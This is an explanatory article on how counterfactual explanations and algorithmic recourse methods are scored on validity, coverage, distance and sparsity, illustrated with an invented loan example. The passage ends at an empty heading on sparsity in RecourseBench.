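# How counterfactual explanations are scored on actionability, sparsity and distance

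## What a counterfactual explanation is and how it is scored

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a model's decision by showing a changed version of the input that would have received the desired decision. The inputs are usually rows of personal data, and the decisions are about matters such as credit, bail or hiring. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) popularised the idea in machine learning. Its standard example is a person with an annual income of £30,000 who is refused a loan. The explanation is that the lender would have offered the loan if the person's income had been £45,000. This states how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, with all other facts held constant, and does not describe the inside of the model, which may have millions of parameters.

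When the altered version is meant as advice, researchers speak of algorithmic recourse. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) defines recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) separates two questions a rejected applicant might have: what profile would have received the loan, and what actions would have led to that profile. The first can be answered from the model's inputs and outputs alone, but the second also requires some account of how the person's circumstances affect one another. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2021) gives an example of an explanation that fails as advice. A lender's model uses income and years in the current job, and the explanation is "higher income". The applicant changes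 jobs to earn more, the years in the job fall to zero, and the model rejects the application again.

Verma and colleagues complain that the vocabulary is not settled, but recent work such as the thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) still distinguishes explanation from recommendation. In practice, most methods compute an explanation and present it as a recommendation, because the causal knowledge needed for a recommendation is rarely available.

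*RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) puts 27 of the many existing methods into one testing framework. Researchers compare methods by scoring the profiles they produce on proximity (how close the profile is to the original input), sparsity (how few features change), actionability (whether a person could make the changes) and plausibility (how well the profile fits real data).

### Two ways to state the problem

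Wachter and colleagues start from the way engineers train a model. In training, an optimiser adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs match the data. To find a counterfactual, they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. Write $x$ for the original input, $x'$ for the altered one, $f(x')$ for the model's numerical output, $y'$ for the output the person would like, and $d$ for some measure of distance. The counterfactual is then the solution of

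$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term penalizes missing the target output, and the second penalizes moving away from the original input. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first penalty relative to the second. The researcher picks a value of $\lambda$ and searches for the best $x'$. If the output is still too far from the target, the researcher raises $\lambda$ and searches again. The search can get stuck at a local optimum, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

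A penalty for missing the target score does not guarantee that the search will reach it. In a test on medical data, Wachter and colleagues looked for profiles with a diabetes risk score of 0.5, and the explanations they print have scores of 0.51. The difference is harmless when an explanation only describes risk. But with a cut-off at exactly 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite decisions, so someone has to check that the returned profile gets the intended one.

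The squared penalty has a second weakness, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) point out in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. Suppose the model approves anyone with an output above 0.5 and the target is set at 1. A profile with an output of 0.8 is already approved but still incurs a penalty of $0.04\lambda$, so the search moves it further from the applicant than necessary. Their method, DiCE, replaces the squared term with a hinge loss, a penalty that drops to zero once the output is far enough past the cut-off. In their formula, that happens at an output of about 0.73.

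The other standard formulation makes the decision a strict condition. Write $h(x')$ for the decision itself, approve or reject, in place of the numerical output:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') = \text{approve}.$$

In this version approval is a strict requirement, so a profile that narrowly misses it is not a candidate, however small its distance. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) solves this problem with a method called MACE. MACE translates the model and the distance into logical formulae and uses a solver to check whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance. If one does, the search continues in the lower half of the interval, and if none does, in the upper half. With distances running from 0 to 1, ten rounds find the distance to the nearest counterfactual to within a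 thousandth. The procedure also proves that no counterfactual lies closer than the lower end of the final interval.

Ustun and colleagues use the same structure for linear models, but they replace the distance with a cost of action and also require the change to belong to a set of actions feasible for that person. If their solver finds no solution, the model offers the person no recourse within that set. When a penalised search finds nothing, that is much weaker evidence that no recourse exists, since the search may have got stuck before reaching a solution.

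### Objective, constraint and score

A desirable property can therefore be an objective, which the search makes as large or as small as it can, or a constraint, which every candidate must satisfy. It can also be a score that a researcher computes afterwards, on profiles produced without regard to it.

Sparsity has been used as an objective, a constraint, a post-processing step and a score. MACE can include the number of changed features in its objective, as a weighted term in the distance. The survey by Karimi and colleagues describes a hard cap of at most $s$ changed features, which leaves the objective free for something else. Mothilal and colleagues leave the count out of their loss and reduce it afterward by setting small changes in numerical features back to the original values, one at a time, for as long as the new decision holds. Nearly every benchmark reports sparsity as a score,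 however the method handled it.

A method has an advantage on the score that matches its own objective, which matters when reading a ranking of methods. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) provides an example. Its algorithm finds a similar person in the training data who received the other decision, then copies that person's values into the applicant's profile a few at a time. One version does no optimising, while the others choose which values to copy so as to improve sparsity, proximity or plausibility. Tests on 40 data sets showed a trade-off between plausibility and either proximity or sparsity. Which version looks best therefore depends largely on the score used, even though they all share the same underlying algorithm.

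Comparisons between unrelated methods follow the pattern less closely. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) benchmarked 11 methods. Among those that treat features as independent, CEM did best on average absolute change, as expected, since its objective includes a term for absolute change. The method of Wachter and colleagues also minimises absolute change but did not do best, because an objective helps only as far as the search succeeds in minimising it.

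The match can also be less visible. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) scores plausibility with a type of density estimator, a model of how common each kind of profile is. Its benchmark also supplies this type of estimator to methods that search for plausible profiles. One of these methods, PPCEF, scored well on plausibility. CCHVAE also scored well but relies on a different kind of generative model, so the shared estimator probably doesn't fully explain PPCEF's score.

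Mothilal and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately evaluated DiCE with formulas that differ from its loss. They warn that DiCE is therefore not guaranteed to score well, especially on sparsity. This is a harder test than scoring a method on its own objective, and a fairer one when the competing methods were designed for other objectives.

### Validity and coverage

Validity and coverage come before the other scores because the others are hard to interpret without them. Validity is the share of returned counterfactuals that receive the desired decision from the model. Coverage is the share of people for whom a method returns any counterfactual.

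Publications do not always distinguish coverage from validity. Suppose a method is run on 100 rejected applicants. It returns profiles for 80 of them, and the model approves 60 of those profiles. Coverage is 80%, and validity is 60 out of 80, or 75%. A more cautious method returns profiles for only 60 applicants, and the model approves every one, so its coverage is 60% and its validity is 100%. Ahmed and colleagues define validity as the proportion of all input instances for which a method produces a successful counterfactual, and on that definition both methods score 60%. The difference still matters to applicants, because the first method gives 20 of them advice that does not work and another 20 no advice, while the second gives 40 no advice.

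Mothilal and colleagues request several profiles per person and count only distinct ones when calculating validity. If four profiles are requested and all are approved, but two are identical, validity is 75%. A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists other versions of validity that replace the yes-or-no check with the model's confidence in the desired decision.

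The survey by Karimi and colleagues defines coverage differently, counting only people for whom a plausible counterfactual exists, so a method is not penalized for failing to find one that doesn't exist. If the 40 people left out by the cautious method had no such counterfactual, its coverage would be perfect under this definition. Applying the definition requires establishing that none existed, which a heuristic search cannot do.

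Some methods reach full coverage by design. MACE does this through its solver. NICE starts from a real record that the model already places in the other class, so it has a valid counterfactual before optimisation begins.

Low coverage or validity can make a method look better on every other score, because papers commonly average distance and sparsity over only the successful cases, as *FlowCF* (2026) does explicitly. Results from Ahmed and colleagues show the effect on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants and reoffending. With a linear model, a method called Gravitational had the smallest average distance, 0.119, compared with 0.162 for the method of Wachter and colleagues. But Gravitational succeeded for only 10% of the people, while the Wachter method succeeded for all of them. The benchmark used at most 50 people per setting, so Gravitational's average covers at most about five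 people. Their distances may be short only because they were already near the approval line.

One remedy is to compare methods only on people for whom both succeeded. Mothilal and colleagues did something similar when they tested DiCE against a rival that often returned too few profiles. They averaged only over the inputs for which the rival returned the number requested.

### A loan example

An invented example illustrates the remaining scores. A lender's model rejects an applicant with an income of 30,000, debt of 20,000 and 2 years of credit history. Across the lender's data, income ranges from 0 to 100,000, debt from 0 to 50,000 and credit history from 0 to 20 years. The model would approve each of four other profiles, A to D.

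Raw changes in money and years are not comparable, so the table shows each change divided by the range of its feature, as in MACE. For example, if income has a range of 100,000, an increase of 15,000 is a change of 0.15. The plus and minus signs show whether a feature increases or decreases.

| Profile | Income | Debt | Years of history | Scaled change in income | Scaled change in debt | Scaled change in history |
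|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 30,000 | 20,000 | 2 | – | – | – |
| A | 45,000 | 20,000 | 2 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 36,000 | 16,000 | 3 | +0.06 | −0.08 | +0.05 |
| C | 50,000 | 10,000 | 6 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| D | 30,000 | 18,000 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.10 |

Profile A is the explanation from Wachter and colleagues in table form, with more income and everything else the same. Profile D may look odd because it is approved with a shorter credit history than the applicant already has. Models trained on real data can behave this way, and neither formulation above excludes such a profile without an added constraint. All four profiles are valid, so a method that returned any one of them would have full validity and full coverage for this applicant.

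There are many valid counterfactuals besides these four. A model that approves an income of 45,000 will normally also approve 45,001, and countless combinations of slightly more income and slightly less debt. A person's valid counterfactuals are all the possible profiles on the approved side of the model's boundary. They all change the decision, so choosing among them requires a score.

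## Measuring distance from the original input

Explainers usually choose among valid profiles by taking the nearest one. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a single definition that covers the many explainers built on this idea, and notes that they use different distances. Distance serves as a proxy for effort. *MCCE* (2021), which presents a method for sampling realistic profiles, treats a short distance as a sign that the changes are easy to act on. But each standard formula rests on an assumption about effort rather than on observations of it, and these assumptions differ enough to change which profile is nearest.

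### Absolute and squared changes

Write $\delta_j$ for the change in feature $j$ divided by some scale for that feature, such as its range in the lender's data. The two most common distances are L1 (Manhattan distance) and L2 (Euclidean distance):

$$d_1 = \sum_j |\delta_j|, \qquad d_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}.$$

In the loan example, profile A has a single change of 0.15, so its L1 and L2 distances are both 0.15. Profile B has changes of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.05. Its L1 distance is 0.19, and its L2 distance is $\sqrt{0.0036 + 0.0064 + 0.0025}$, or about 0.112. A is nearer under L1, but B is nearer under L2.

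Using L1 assumes that effort grows in proportion to the change and adds up across features, so changing income by 15% of its range is as hard as changing three features by 5% each. Using L2 assumes that large changes are disproportionately hard, since doubling a change quadruples its contribution to the sum under the square root. Neither assumption is obviously right for a loan applicant. Someone due a promotion might find the income change easy, while the alternative would require three separate changes.

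The choice of distance measure also affects which profiles a search finds. Suppose a linear model's score must rise by 1, and a one-unit scaled change adds 3 points if made to the first feature and 2 if made to the second. The smallest L1 change alters only the first feature, by 0.33. The smallest L2 change alters both in proportion to their effect, by 0.23 and 0.15. Minimising L1 therefore tends to leave most features unchanged.

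*TabChange* (2026) also uses Euclidean distance (L2) to decide which counterfactuals are valid. It labels a counterfactual invalid if a competing method found a closer one for the same person, even if the model approves the farther one and it satisfies the data set's constraints. If one method returned A and another returned B, A would be invalid under this rule, and B would be invalid if the rule used L1 instead.

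Another option is the L∞ distance, $\max_j |\delta_j|$, which counts only the largest change. It assumes that effort depends only on the hardest single change.

| Profile | L1 | L2 | Largest change | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.15 | 1 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.112 | 0.08 | 3 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.346 | 0.20 | 3 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.108 | 0.10 | 2 |

Profile D has the smallest L1 and L2 distances despite its shorter credit history, because these formulas depend on the size of a change, not its direction.

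*GeCo* (2021) uses a weighted sum of the number of changed features, L1 and L∞. It takes the formula from MACE but notes that the MACE software fixes the weights so that only L1 remains. Setting such weights is awkward because nobody knows how many extra changed features a smaller maximum change is worth. *P²CE* (2026) avoids weights by treating the average change, the largest change and the number of changes as separate objectives. It looks for profiles that no other profile beats on all three. In the loan example, this would eliminate C, which is worse than A on every objective, and leave A, B and D.

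### Choosing a scale

Without scaling, one year of credit history would count as much as one unit of currency. Wachter and colleagues show the effect of scaling on a data set of American law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, previous grade-point average (GPA) and law school entrance exam (LSAT) score. They then used three distance measures to search for profiles with an average predicted grade.

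With raw squared Euclidean distance, the search mostly changed GPA, because GPAs span only a few points and changing them adds little to the distance. One student's GPA went from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. When Wachter and colleagues scaled the changes by the standard deviation, the two GPAs moved only to 2.9 and 3.5, and most of the change was in the exam score. With L1 distance and a different scale, described below, GPA did not change for any of the five students in the printed results. This last step changed both the scale and the form of the distance, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

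Dividing by the range is simple, but one extreme record can stretch the range. Suppose the lender's data gains one customer with an income of 1,000,000, which makes the income range ten times as large. A's distance falls from 0.15 to 0.015. B's L2 distance only falls from 0.112 to 0.095, because B also changes debt and credit history. A customer unrelated to the applicant has made A far nearer than B under L2 as well. The standard deviation, which *FlowCF* uses, is less sensitive to extreme values but still affected by them.

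Wachter and colleagues recommend the median absolute deviation, or MAD, as a first choice. To calculate it, take the median of a feature, find how far each person is from that median, and take the median of those differences. The distance is then

$$d_{\text{MAD}}(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{|x'_j - x_j|}{\text{MAD}_j}, \qquad \text{MAD}_j = \text{median}_i \,\bigl|x_{ij} - \text{median}_l(x_{lj})\bigr|,$$

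where $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ for person $i$. A single very rich customer barely moves a median, so the problem with the range disappears.

The ranking still depends on the reference population. Suppose the MADs are 10,000 for income, 5,000 for debt and 4 years for credit history. Profile A scores $15{,}000/10{,}000 = 1.5$, and B scores $0.6 + 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.65$. If the lender instead calculates the MADs on a group of customers with more similar incomes and more varied debts, it might get 5,000 for income and 10,000 for debt. A then scores 3.0 and B scores $1.2 + 0.4 + 0.25 = 1.85$. The order has reversed, even though the applicant, the model and the two profiles are the same.

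The distance assumes that a feature that varies widely between people takes little effort for one person to change. Wachter and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the distance reflects how volatile each feature is. But variation between people can be a poor guide to what one person can change. For example, a lender's customers vary widely in age, which none of them can change.

MAD weighting also fails when more than half of the people share the same value. If most customers have no missed payments, for instance, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. The evaluator in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) replaces a zero MAD with a unit specified for the feature, or with 0.000001 if there is none. In the second case, a difference of one missed payment counts as a million and outweighs every other feature. When papers use MAD without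 stating a remedy, readers have to guess how such features were handled.

### Percentiles and personal weights

Ustun and colleagues measure a change by how many people it would carry the applicant past. Let $Q_j(v)$ be the share of the population whose value for feature $j$ is at most $v$. Their main cost is the maximum percentile shift:

$$\text{cost}(x, x') = \max_j \, \bigl|Q_j(x'_j) - Q_j(x_j)\bigr|.$$

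Suppose 40% of people earn at most 30,000, 50% at most 36,000 and 62% at most 45,000. Profile A's distance is then 0.22. If B's changes in debt and credit history are also no more than 10 percentiles each, B's distance is 0.10. This distance doesn't depend on the units, and a millionaire in the data takes up only one place in the ranking.

The result is also easy to interpret, and easier to explain to a regulator than an average of scaled changes would be. If the minimum cost of a successful action is 0.25, the person has to move at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. Ustun and colleagues used this measure to compare two credit models, one trained on everybody and one without people under 35. They set the cut-offs so that each model approved 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second.

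However, the maximum ignores every change except the largest, and it treats a move from the 50th to the 55th percentile as equal to a move from the 90th to the 95th. For lists of suggested actions, Ustun and colleagues therefore propose a second cost, which makes further increases harder for people who are already near the top:

$$\text{cost}(x, x') = \sum_j \log \frac{1 - Q_j(x_j)}{1 - Q_j(x'_j)}.$$

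The paper prints the fraction inverted, which would give every increase a negative cost. With the fraction as written above, the first move has a cost of 0.11 and the second 0.69. Reductions, such as paying off debt, still have negative costs unless the researcher reverses the feature first. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) proposes a symmetric version, in which changes are harder for people who start near either end of the distribution.

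By default, both of Ustun and colleagues' costs treat a percentile of income as equal in difficulty to a percentile of any other feature. They acknowledge this and suggest that an expert could set the relative difficulty. *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (2022) lets the user do so, with a positive weight $\gamma_j$ for each feature:

$$d_\gamma(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_j \gamma_j\, \delta_j^2}.$$

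If the loan applicant gives debt a weight of 4 and everything else a weight of 1, B's distance rises from 0.112 to 0.178. A's distance stays at 0.15, so A becomes the nearer profile. Using applicants' own weights is the most direct way to address the complaint that distances ignore effort, but it makes benchmarking difficult because public data sets do not include these weights and someone has to ask the people concerned.

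### Categories

Loan applications also contain categories, such as whether the applicant rents or owns a home, and subtraction does not work on them. Gower distance handles numerical and categorical features together. With $n$ features in total,

$$d_{\text{Gower}}(x, x') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j, \qquad g_j = \begin{cases} |x'_j - x_j| / \text{range}_j & \text{if feature } j \text{ is numerical,} \\ 1 & \text{if it is a category that changes,} \\ 0 & \text{if it is a category that stays the same.} \end{cases}$$

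For the three numerical features in the loan example, Gower distance is the range-scaled L1 distance divided by three. The distance that Brughmans and colleagues use in NICE adds the same terms without the division, although its name includes "Euclidean". The software package *counterfactuals* (2023) uses Gower distance by default for all three of its methods, but the user can replace it.

Gower distance treats any change of category as equal in difficulty to moving a numerical feature across its entire range. Going from renting to owning would count as much as going from no income to the highest income in the data, and so would changing from one type of rental contract to another.

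One-hot encoding, which software often uses to store categories, makes this worse. It gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the others. If housing has the columns "rents", "owns" and "other", a move from renting to owning changes two columns and adds 2 to the L1 distance. A numerical feature scaled to its range, or a yes-or-no feature stored in a single column, can add at most 1. If only housing changes, the L2 distance is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Ahmed and colleagues score proximity by Euclidean (L2) distance, and their version of the Adult income data has 51 encoded features, so their scores probably include this effect. Halving the contribution of one-hot columns corrects this, as does comparing the original categories directly, which is how Gower distance works.

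Furman and colleagues combine Euclidean distance for numerical features with Hamming distance, which counts mismatches, for categories. They weight the two parts by the number of features of each type. With $m$ numerical and $k$ categorical features, a formula that fits this description is

$$d_{\text{EH}}(x, x') = \frac{m}{m+k} \sqrt{\sum_{j \in \text{num}} \delta_j^2} \;+\; \frac{k}{m+k} \cdot \frac{\text{number of categories changed}}{k}.$$

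*CERTIFAI* (2019) had already used the same weights, but with absolute changes instead of Euclidean distance. If housing is added to the three numerical features of the loan example, profile A scores $0.75 \times 0.15 = 0.11$ if housing stays the same and 0.36 if it changes. Moving income alone across its full range would score 0.75, three times as much as changing housing alone. Gower distance gives 0.25 for either change.

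Other papers use different weights. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* takes the plain average of a numerical part and a categorical part. Housing, the only category, would then count as much as income, debt and credit history together. *ElliCE* (2026) defines a mixed distance that lets the researcher set a weight for each category, but uses Euclidean distance in its own experiments. *FlowCF* and *FCx* (2026) report numerical and categorical changes separately. This avoids an arbitrary weight, but one method can then rank first on numerical changes and another on categorical changes. *FCx* also multiplies its distances by −1, so a higher proximity score in that paper means a closer profile.

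### Correlated features

All the distances so far treat features as separate. If people with higher incomes usually have higher savings too, a profile with more of both pays twice for what may be one development in the person's life. Mahalanobis distance is the standard reply:

$$d_M(x, x') = \sqrt{(x' - x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x' - x)}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. When the features are uncorrelated, this is Euclidean distance with the change in each feature divided by that feature's standard deviation.

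Suppose income and savings have a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by one standard deviation gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05, compared with a Euclidean distance of 1.41. Raising income and lowering savings by the same amounts gives 3.16, because few people have that combination. Raising income alone gives 1.67, so changing both features can be scored as easier than changing one. This scoring assumes that changes in line with the usual pattern take less effort. That assumption can conflict with the aim of changing few features, and it can also be false, since a pay rise does not by itself increase savings.

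*FOCUS* (2019) presents a method for models made of decision trees that can minimise either Euclidean or Mahalanobis distance. It uses Mahalanobis distance to compare the method with DACE, because the function DACE minimises includes that distance. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) points to robust versions of Mahalanobis distance, which are useful because extreme records distort a covariance matrix much as they distort a range.

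Wachter and colleagues defend treating features as independent. One purpose of an explanation is to help people find mistakes in their data, and a clerk who mistypes an income does not usually mistype the savings to match. They also argue that an accurate account of how features affect one another is very hard to build and to explain to a lay person. The first argument is convincing for checking records but doesn't apply to advice, where one change can cause another.

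### Sampling the applicant and the counterfactual together

Mahalanobis distance is still measured from the applicant. In *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) change the starting point too. They first interpret distance in terms of probability, where minimising squared Euclidean distance amounts to looking for the most probable point in a normal distribution centred on the applicant, with the same spread in every direction. That distribution isn't based on the lender's data, so it can favour profiles that hardly anyone has.

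Their alternative is to treat the applicant $x$ and the counterfactual $x'$ as two related draws from the same population. If the population has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the joint distribution is

$$\begin{pmatrix} x \\ x' \end{pmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\left( \begin{pmatrix} \mu \\ \mu \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} \Sigma & \alpha\Sigma \\ \alpha\Sigma & \Sigma \end{pmatrix} \right).$$

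The researcher sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Near 1, the two profiles are almost identical, and at 0 they are unrelated. By the standard rule for normal distributions, once $x$ is known, $x'$ has mean $c = (1-\alpha)\mu + \alpha x$ and covariance $(1-\alpha^2)\Sigma$. Taking the logarithm of the density, multiplying by −2 and dropping constants leaves $(x'-c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x'-c)$ divided by $1-\alpha^2$. The divisor is the same for every candidate, so the weight on the model's output can absorb it. The result is

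$$d_\alpha^2(x, x') = (x' - c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x' - c), \qquad c = (1-\alpha)\mu + \alpha x.$$

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, measured from a point on the line between the applicant and the average person. (One passage in the paper has a minus sign in front of $\alpha x$, but the derivation gives a plus.)

If income is the only feature, with a mean of 50,000, a standard deviation of 20,000 and $\alpha = 0.8$, then $c$ is 34,000 for the loan applicant, who earns 30,000. Profile B's income of 36,000 is 0.1 standard deviations from $c$, profile A's 45,000 is 0.55, and the applicant's current income is 0.2. Keeping the current income therefore counts as a larger change than raising it to 36,000. This measure is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, because it is not zero when nothing changes.

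Expanding the square shows that, up to a constant, $d_\alpha^2$ equals $\alpha$ times the squared Mahalanobis distance to the applicant plus $1-\alpha$ times the squared Mahalanobis distance to the average person. The oddity arises because this mixes proximity with a simple form of plausibility. Williams and colleagues reject the more obvious approach of adding a penalty for distance from the mean to the usual objective, arguing that it makes the applicant depend on the counterfactual. As a formula, though, their own objective has the same two parts.

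They tested the proposal by substituting it for the existing distance in four methods: Wachter and colleagues', Mothilal and colleagues', FACE, and Growing Spheres. They ran each version on four data sets and generated 3,000 counterfactuals per method. One score, the share of a counterfactual's five nearest neighbours in the real data that have the desired label, rose in all 16 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. For the Wachter method, it rose from 0.06 to 0.12 on the Adult data and from 0.18 to 0.42 on a data set about rice. Euclidean distance from the original increased in 15 of the 16 comparisons, as expected when it is no longer the objective.

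The neighbour score improves consistently but often stays low. CCHVAE, which searches with a generative model of the data, scored 1.00 on Adult, while three of the four modified methods stayed below 0.20. Williams and colleagues write that, for the Wachter method, their distance reduced unnecessary changes, meaning those that could be undone without losing the new decision, on every data set except one about home-equity credit. In their figures, however, these changes also increased on the rice data. On the home-equity data, the average number of unnecessary changes rose from 1.8 to 6.9. They explain that the direction in which these data vary most hardly affects the model's decision, so the search has to make many small changes in other directions.

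The derivation also depends on the data being roughly normal. If customers fall into two clusters, the average person may lie in the empty space between them, and the formula pulls the counterfactual towards that space. Categorical features need to be transformed first. The mean covers the whole population, including people the model rejects. The theory also provides no way to choose $\alpha$. A survey in the same paper found no consistent preference among users for the resulting explanations.

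*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that replacing a distance with a probability changes the description of a change from how difficult it is to how likely it is. An easy change can still be unlikely. For example, cancelling an unused credit card takes one phone call, but few people in a data set may have done it.

### Distances in current use

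Researchers still use the simple formulas despite newer proposals. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists Mahalanobis, Gower, cosine and several other distances, but identifies L2 as especially common. According to the review, the choice of distance significantly affects results.

Papers from 2026 divide fairly evenly between L1 and L2. For numerical features, *TabChange*, *ElliCE*, *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* and the benchmarks by Furman et al. and Ahmed et al. use some form of Euclidean distance (L2). *FlowCF*, *FCx*, *P²CE* and *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) use absolute changes (L1). MAD scaling is also still used, for example in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026). None of these definitions corrects for correlation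 between features.

A proximity of 0.2 in one paper therefore cannot be compared with 0.2 in another without checking the norm, the scale and the treatment of categories. Even within one paper, a ranking may depend on which distance is used, and the simplest safeguard is to calculate several. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), which asks language models to produce counterfactuals for their own decisions, does this for one of its models. Its alternatives include MAD-weighted L1 and a distance based on text embeddings. The extra scores take almost no computing time because the counterfactuals have already been generated.

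## Counting how many features change

Distance measures how far a profile is from the applicant's, but not how many features the person would have to change. Profile B is closer to the loan applicant than profile A under L2, yet B changes three features and A changes only one. Sparsity measures the number of features changed, whatever the size of each change, so raising income by 1 counts the same as raising it by 50,000.

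The usual argument for changing few features is that people find short explanations easier to understand. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, object that most researchers base this on intuition, and that when researchers do name an ideal number, it ranges from one or two changes to as many as 30.

### Three formulas with one name

The basic measure is the L0 count. With $n$ features,

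$$s(x, x') = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x'_j \neq x_j],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the feature has changed and 0 if it has not. Some researchers divide by $n$ to get the share of features changed, and others subtract that share from 1 to get the share unchanged.

| Profile | Features changed | Share changed | Share unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| B | 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
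| D | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

All three measures are called sparsity, but a low number is good in the first two columns and bad in the last. Ahmed and colleagues report the number of features changed. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2023) reports the share changed, and describes GeCo as having the highest sparsity because it changes about 74% of features. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) follows Mothilal and colleagues in defining sparsity as the share unchanged, which would give GeCo a low score of about 0.26.

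A valid counterfactual changes at least one feature, so an average below 1 cannot be a plain count of changed features. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to reproduce the published results of a method called APAS, they compared an original "L0 distance" of 0.093 with their own figure of 0.068. Neither figure can be a plain count, although L0 means a count in their main tables.

Mamun and colleagues recommend the plain count for communicating with users, because a patient can see from it how many things to change, however many inputs the model has. The share of features changed makes data sets of different sizes look comparable but doesn't show how many changes a person must make. The data sets in the disagreement study have between 5 and 168 features, so changing 20% of them means changing one feature in the smallest data set and about 34 in the largest. The share also depends on whether the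 denominator includes features nobody can change, such as age.

### Why L1 leaves features alone and L2 does not

The count is hard to minimise directly because each feature's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the feature changes and then stays flat, which leaves a gradient-based search with no slope to follow. Many methods penalise L1 distance instead, which also tends to keep the number of changed features low.

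The linear model from the previous section, whose score must rise by 1, shows why. Its two features add 3 and 2 points per unit, and a hypothetical third adds only 0.1. Under L1, raising the score by one point requires a third of a unit of distance through the first feature, half a unit through the second and ten units through the third. These rates stay the same however far a feature has already moved, so the solution with the smallest total change changes only the first feature.

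Under L2 the price depends on how far the feature has moved. Minimising L2 gives the same answer as minimising its square, and the slope of $\delta_j^2$ is $2\delta_j$, which is zero at the start. The first small step in any feature is therefore almost free, and the search takes it wherever it helps at all. If $w_j$ is the number of points that feature $j$ adds per unit, the solution is

$$\delta_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k^2},$$

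or changes of 0.23, 0.15 and 0.008. All three features count as changed, even though the last one contributes almost nothing. If it were credit history, with its range of 20 years, the advice would include waiting an extra eight weeks.

L1 does not guarantee a sparse answer. If the first feature reaches its limit before the score has risen enough, the search has to change a second one. A numerical search may also leave a feature's change close to zero rather than exactly zero. When Ahmed and colleagues tested their version of the Wachter method on a small artificial problem, weighting the L1 distance by MAD cut the change in a feature it penalized heavily from 0.2383 to 0.0034. A strict count of changed features would still include that one.

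### What counts as a change

The remedy is a tolerance $\tau$, below which a movement counts as none:

$$s_\tau(x, x') = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[|\delta_j| > \tau\bigr].$$

In the loan example, a scaled movement of 0.0034 would be 340 in income or about 25 days of credit history. An applicant would probably regard the 340 as a change, but the 25 days disappear if the lender records credit history in whole years. Setting a tolerance for each feature in its own units therefore makes more sense than applying one number to all the scaled features. Ahmed and colleagues' formula for the count includes no tolerance.

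A small change left out of the count stays in the profile, and the model's approval may depend on it. Removing the change safely requires a step like DiCE's post-processing, which checks the decision again.

Rounding raises the same problem. Keane and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual house with 2.312 rooms, which is very close to a house with 2 rooms but makes no sense. Rounding down to 2 removes the change and may also restore the original decision. Rounding up to 3 keeps the change but makes it more than three times as large. A benchmark should round first, then check the decision, and then count the changes and measure the distance.

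The count also depends on whether features are counted before or after one-hot encoding. Brughmans and colleagues treat the Adult income data as 14 features, while the version that Ahmed and colleagues use has 51 encoded columns. A counterfactual that changes only a person's occupation changes one of the 14 features (7%) before encoding, but two of the 51 columns (4%) after it, because switching a category alters two columns. The original features are the better unit because the person makes one change either way.

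### Sparsity in RecourseBench

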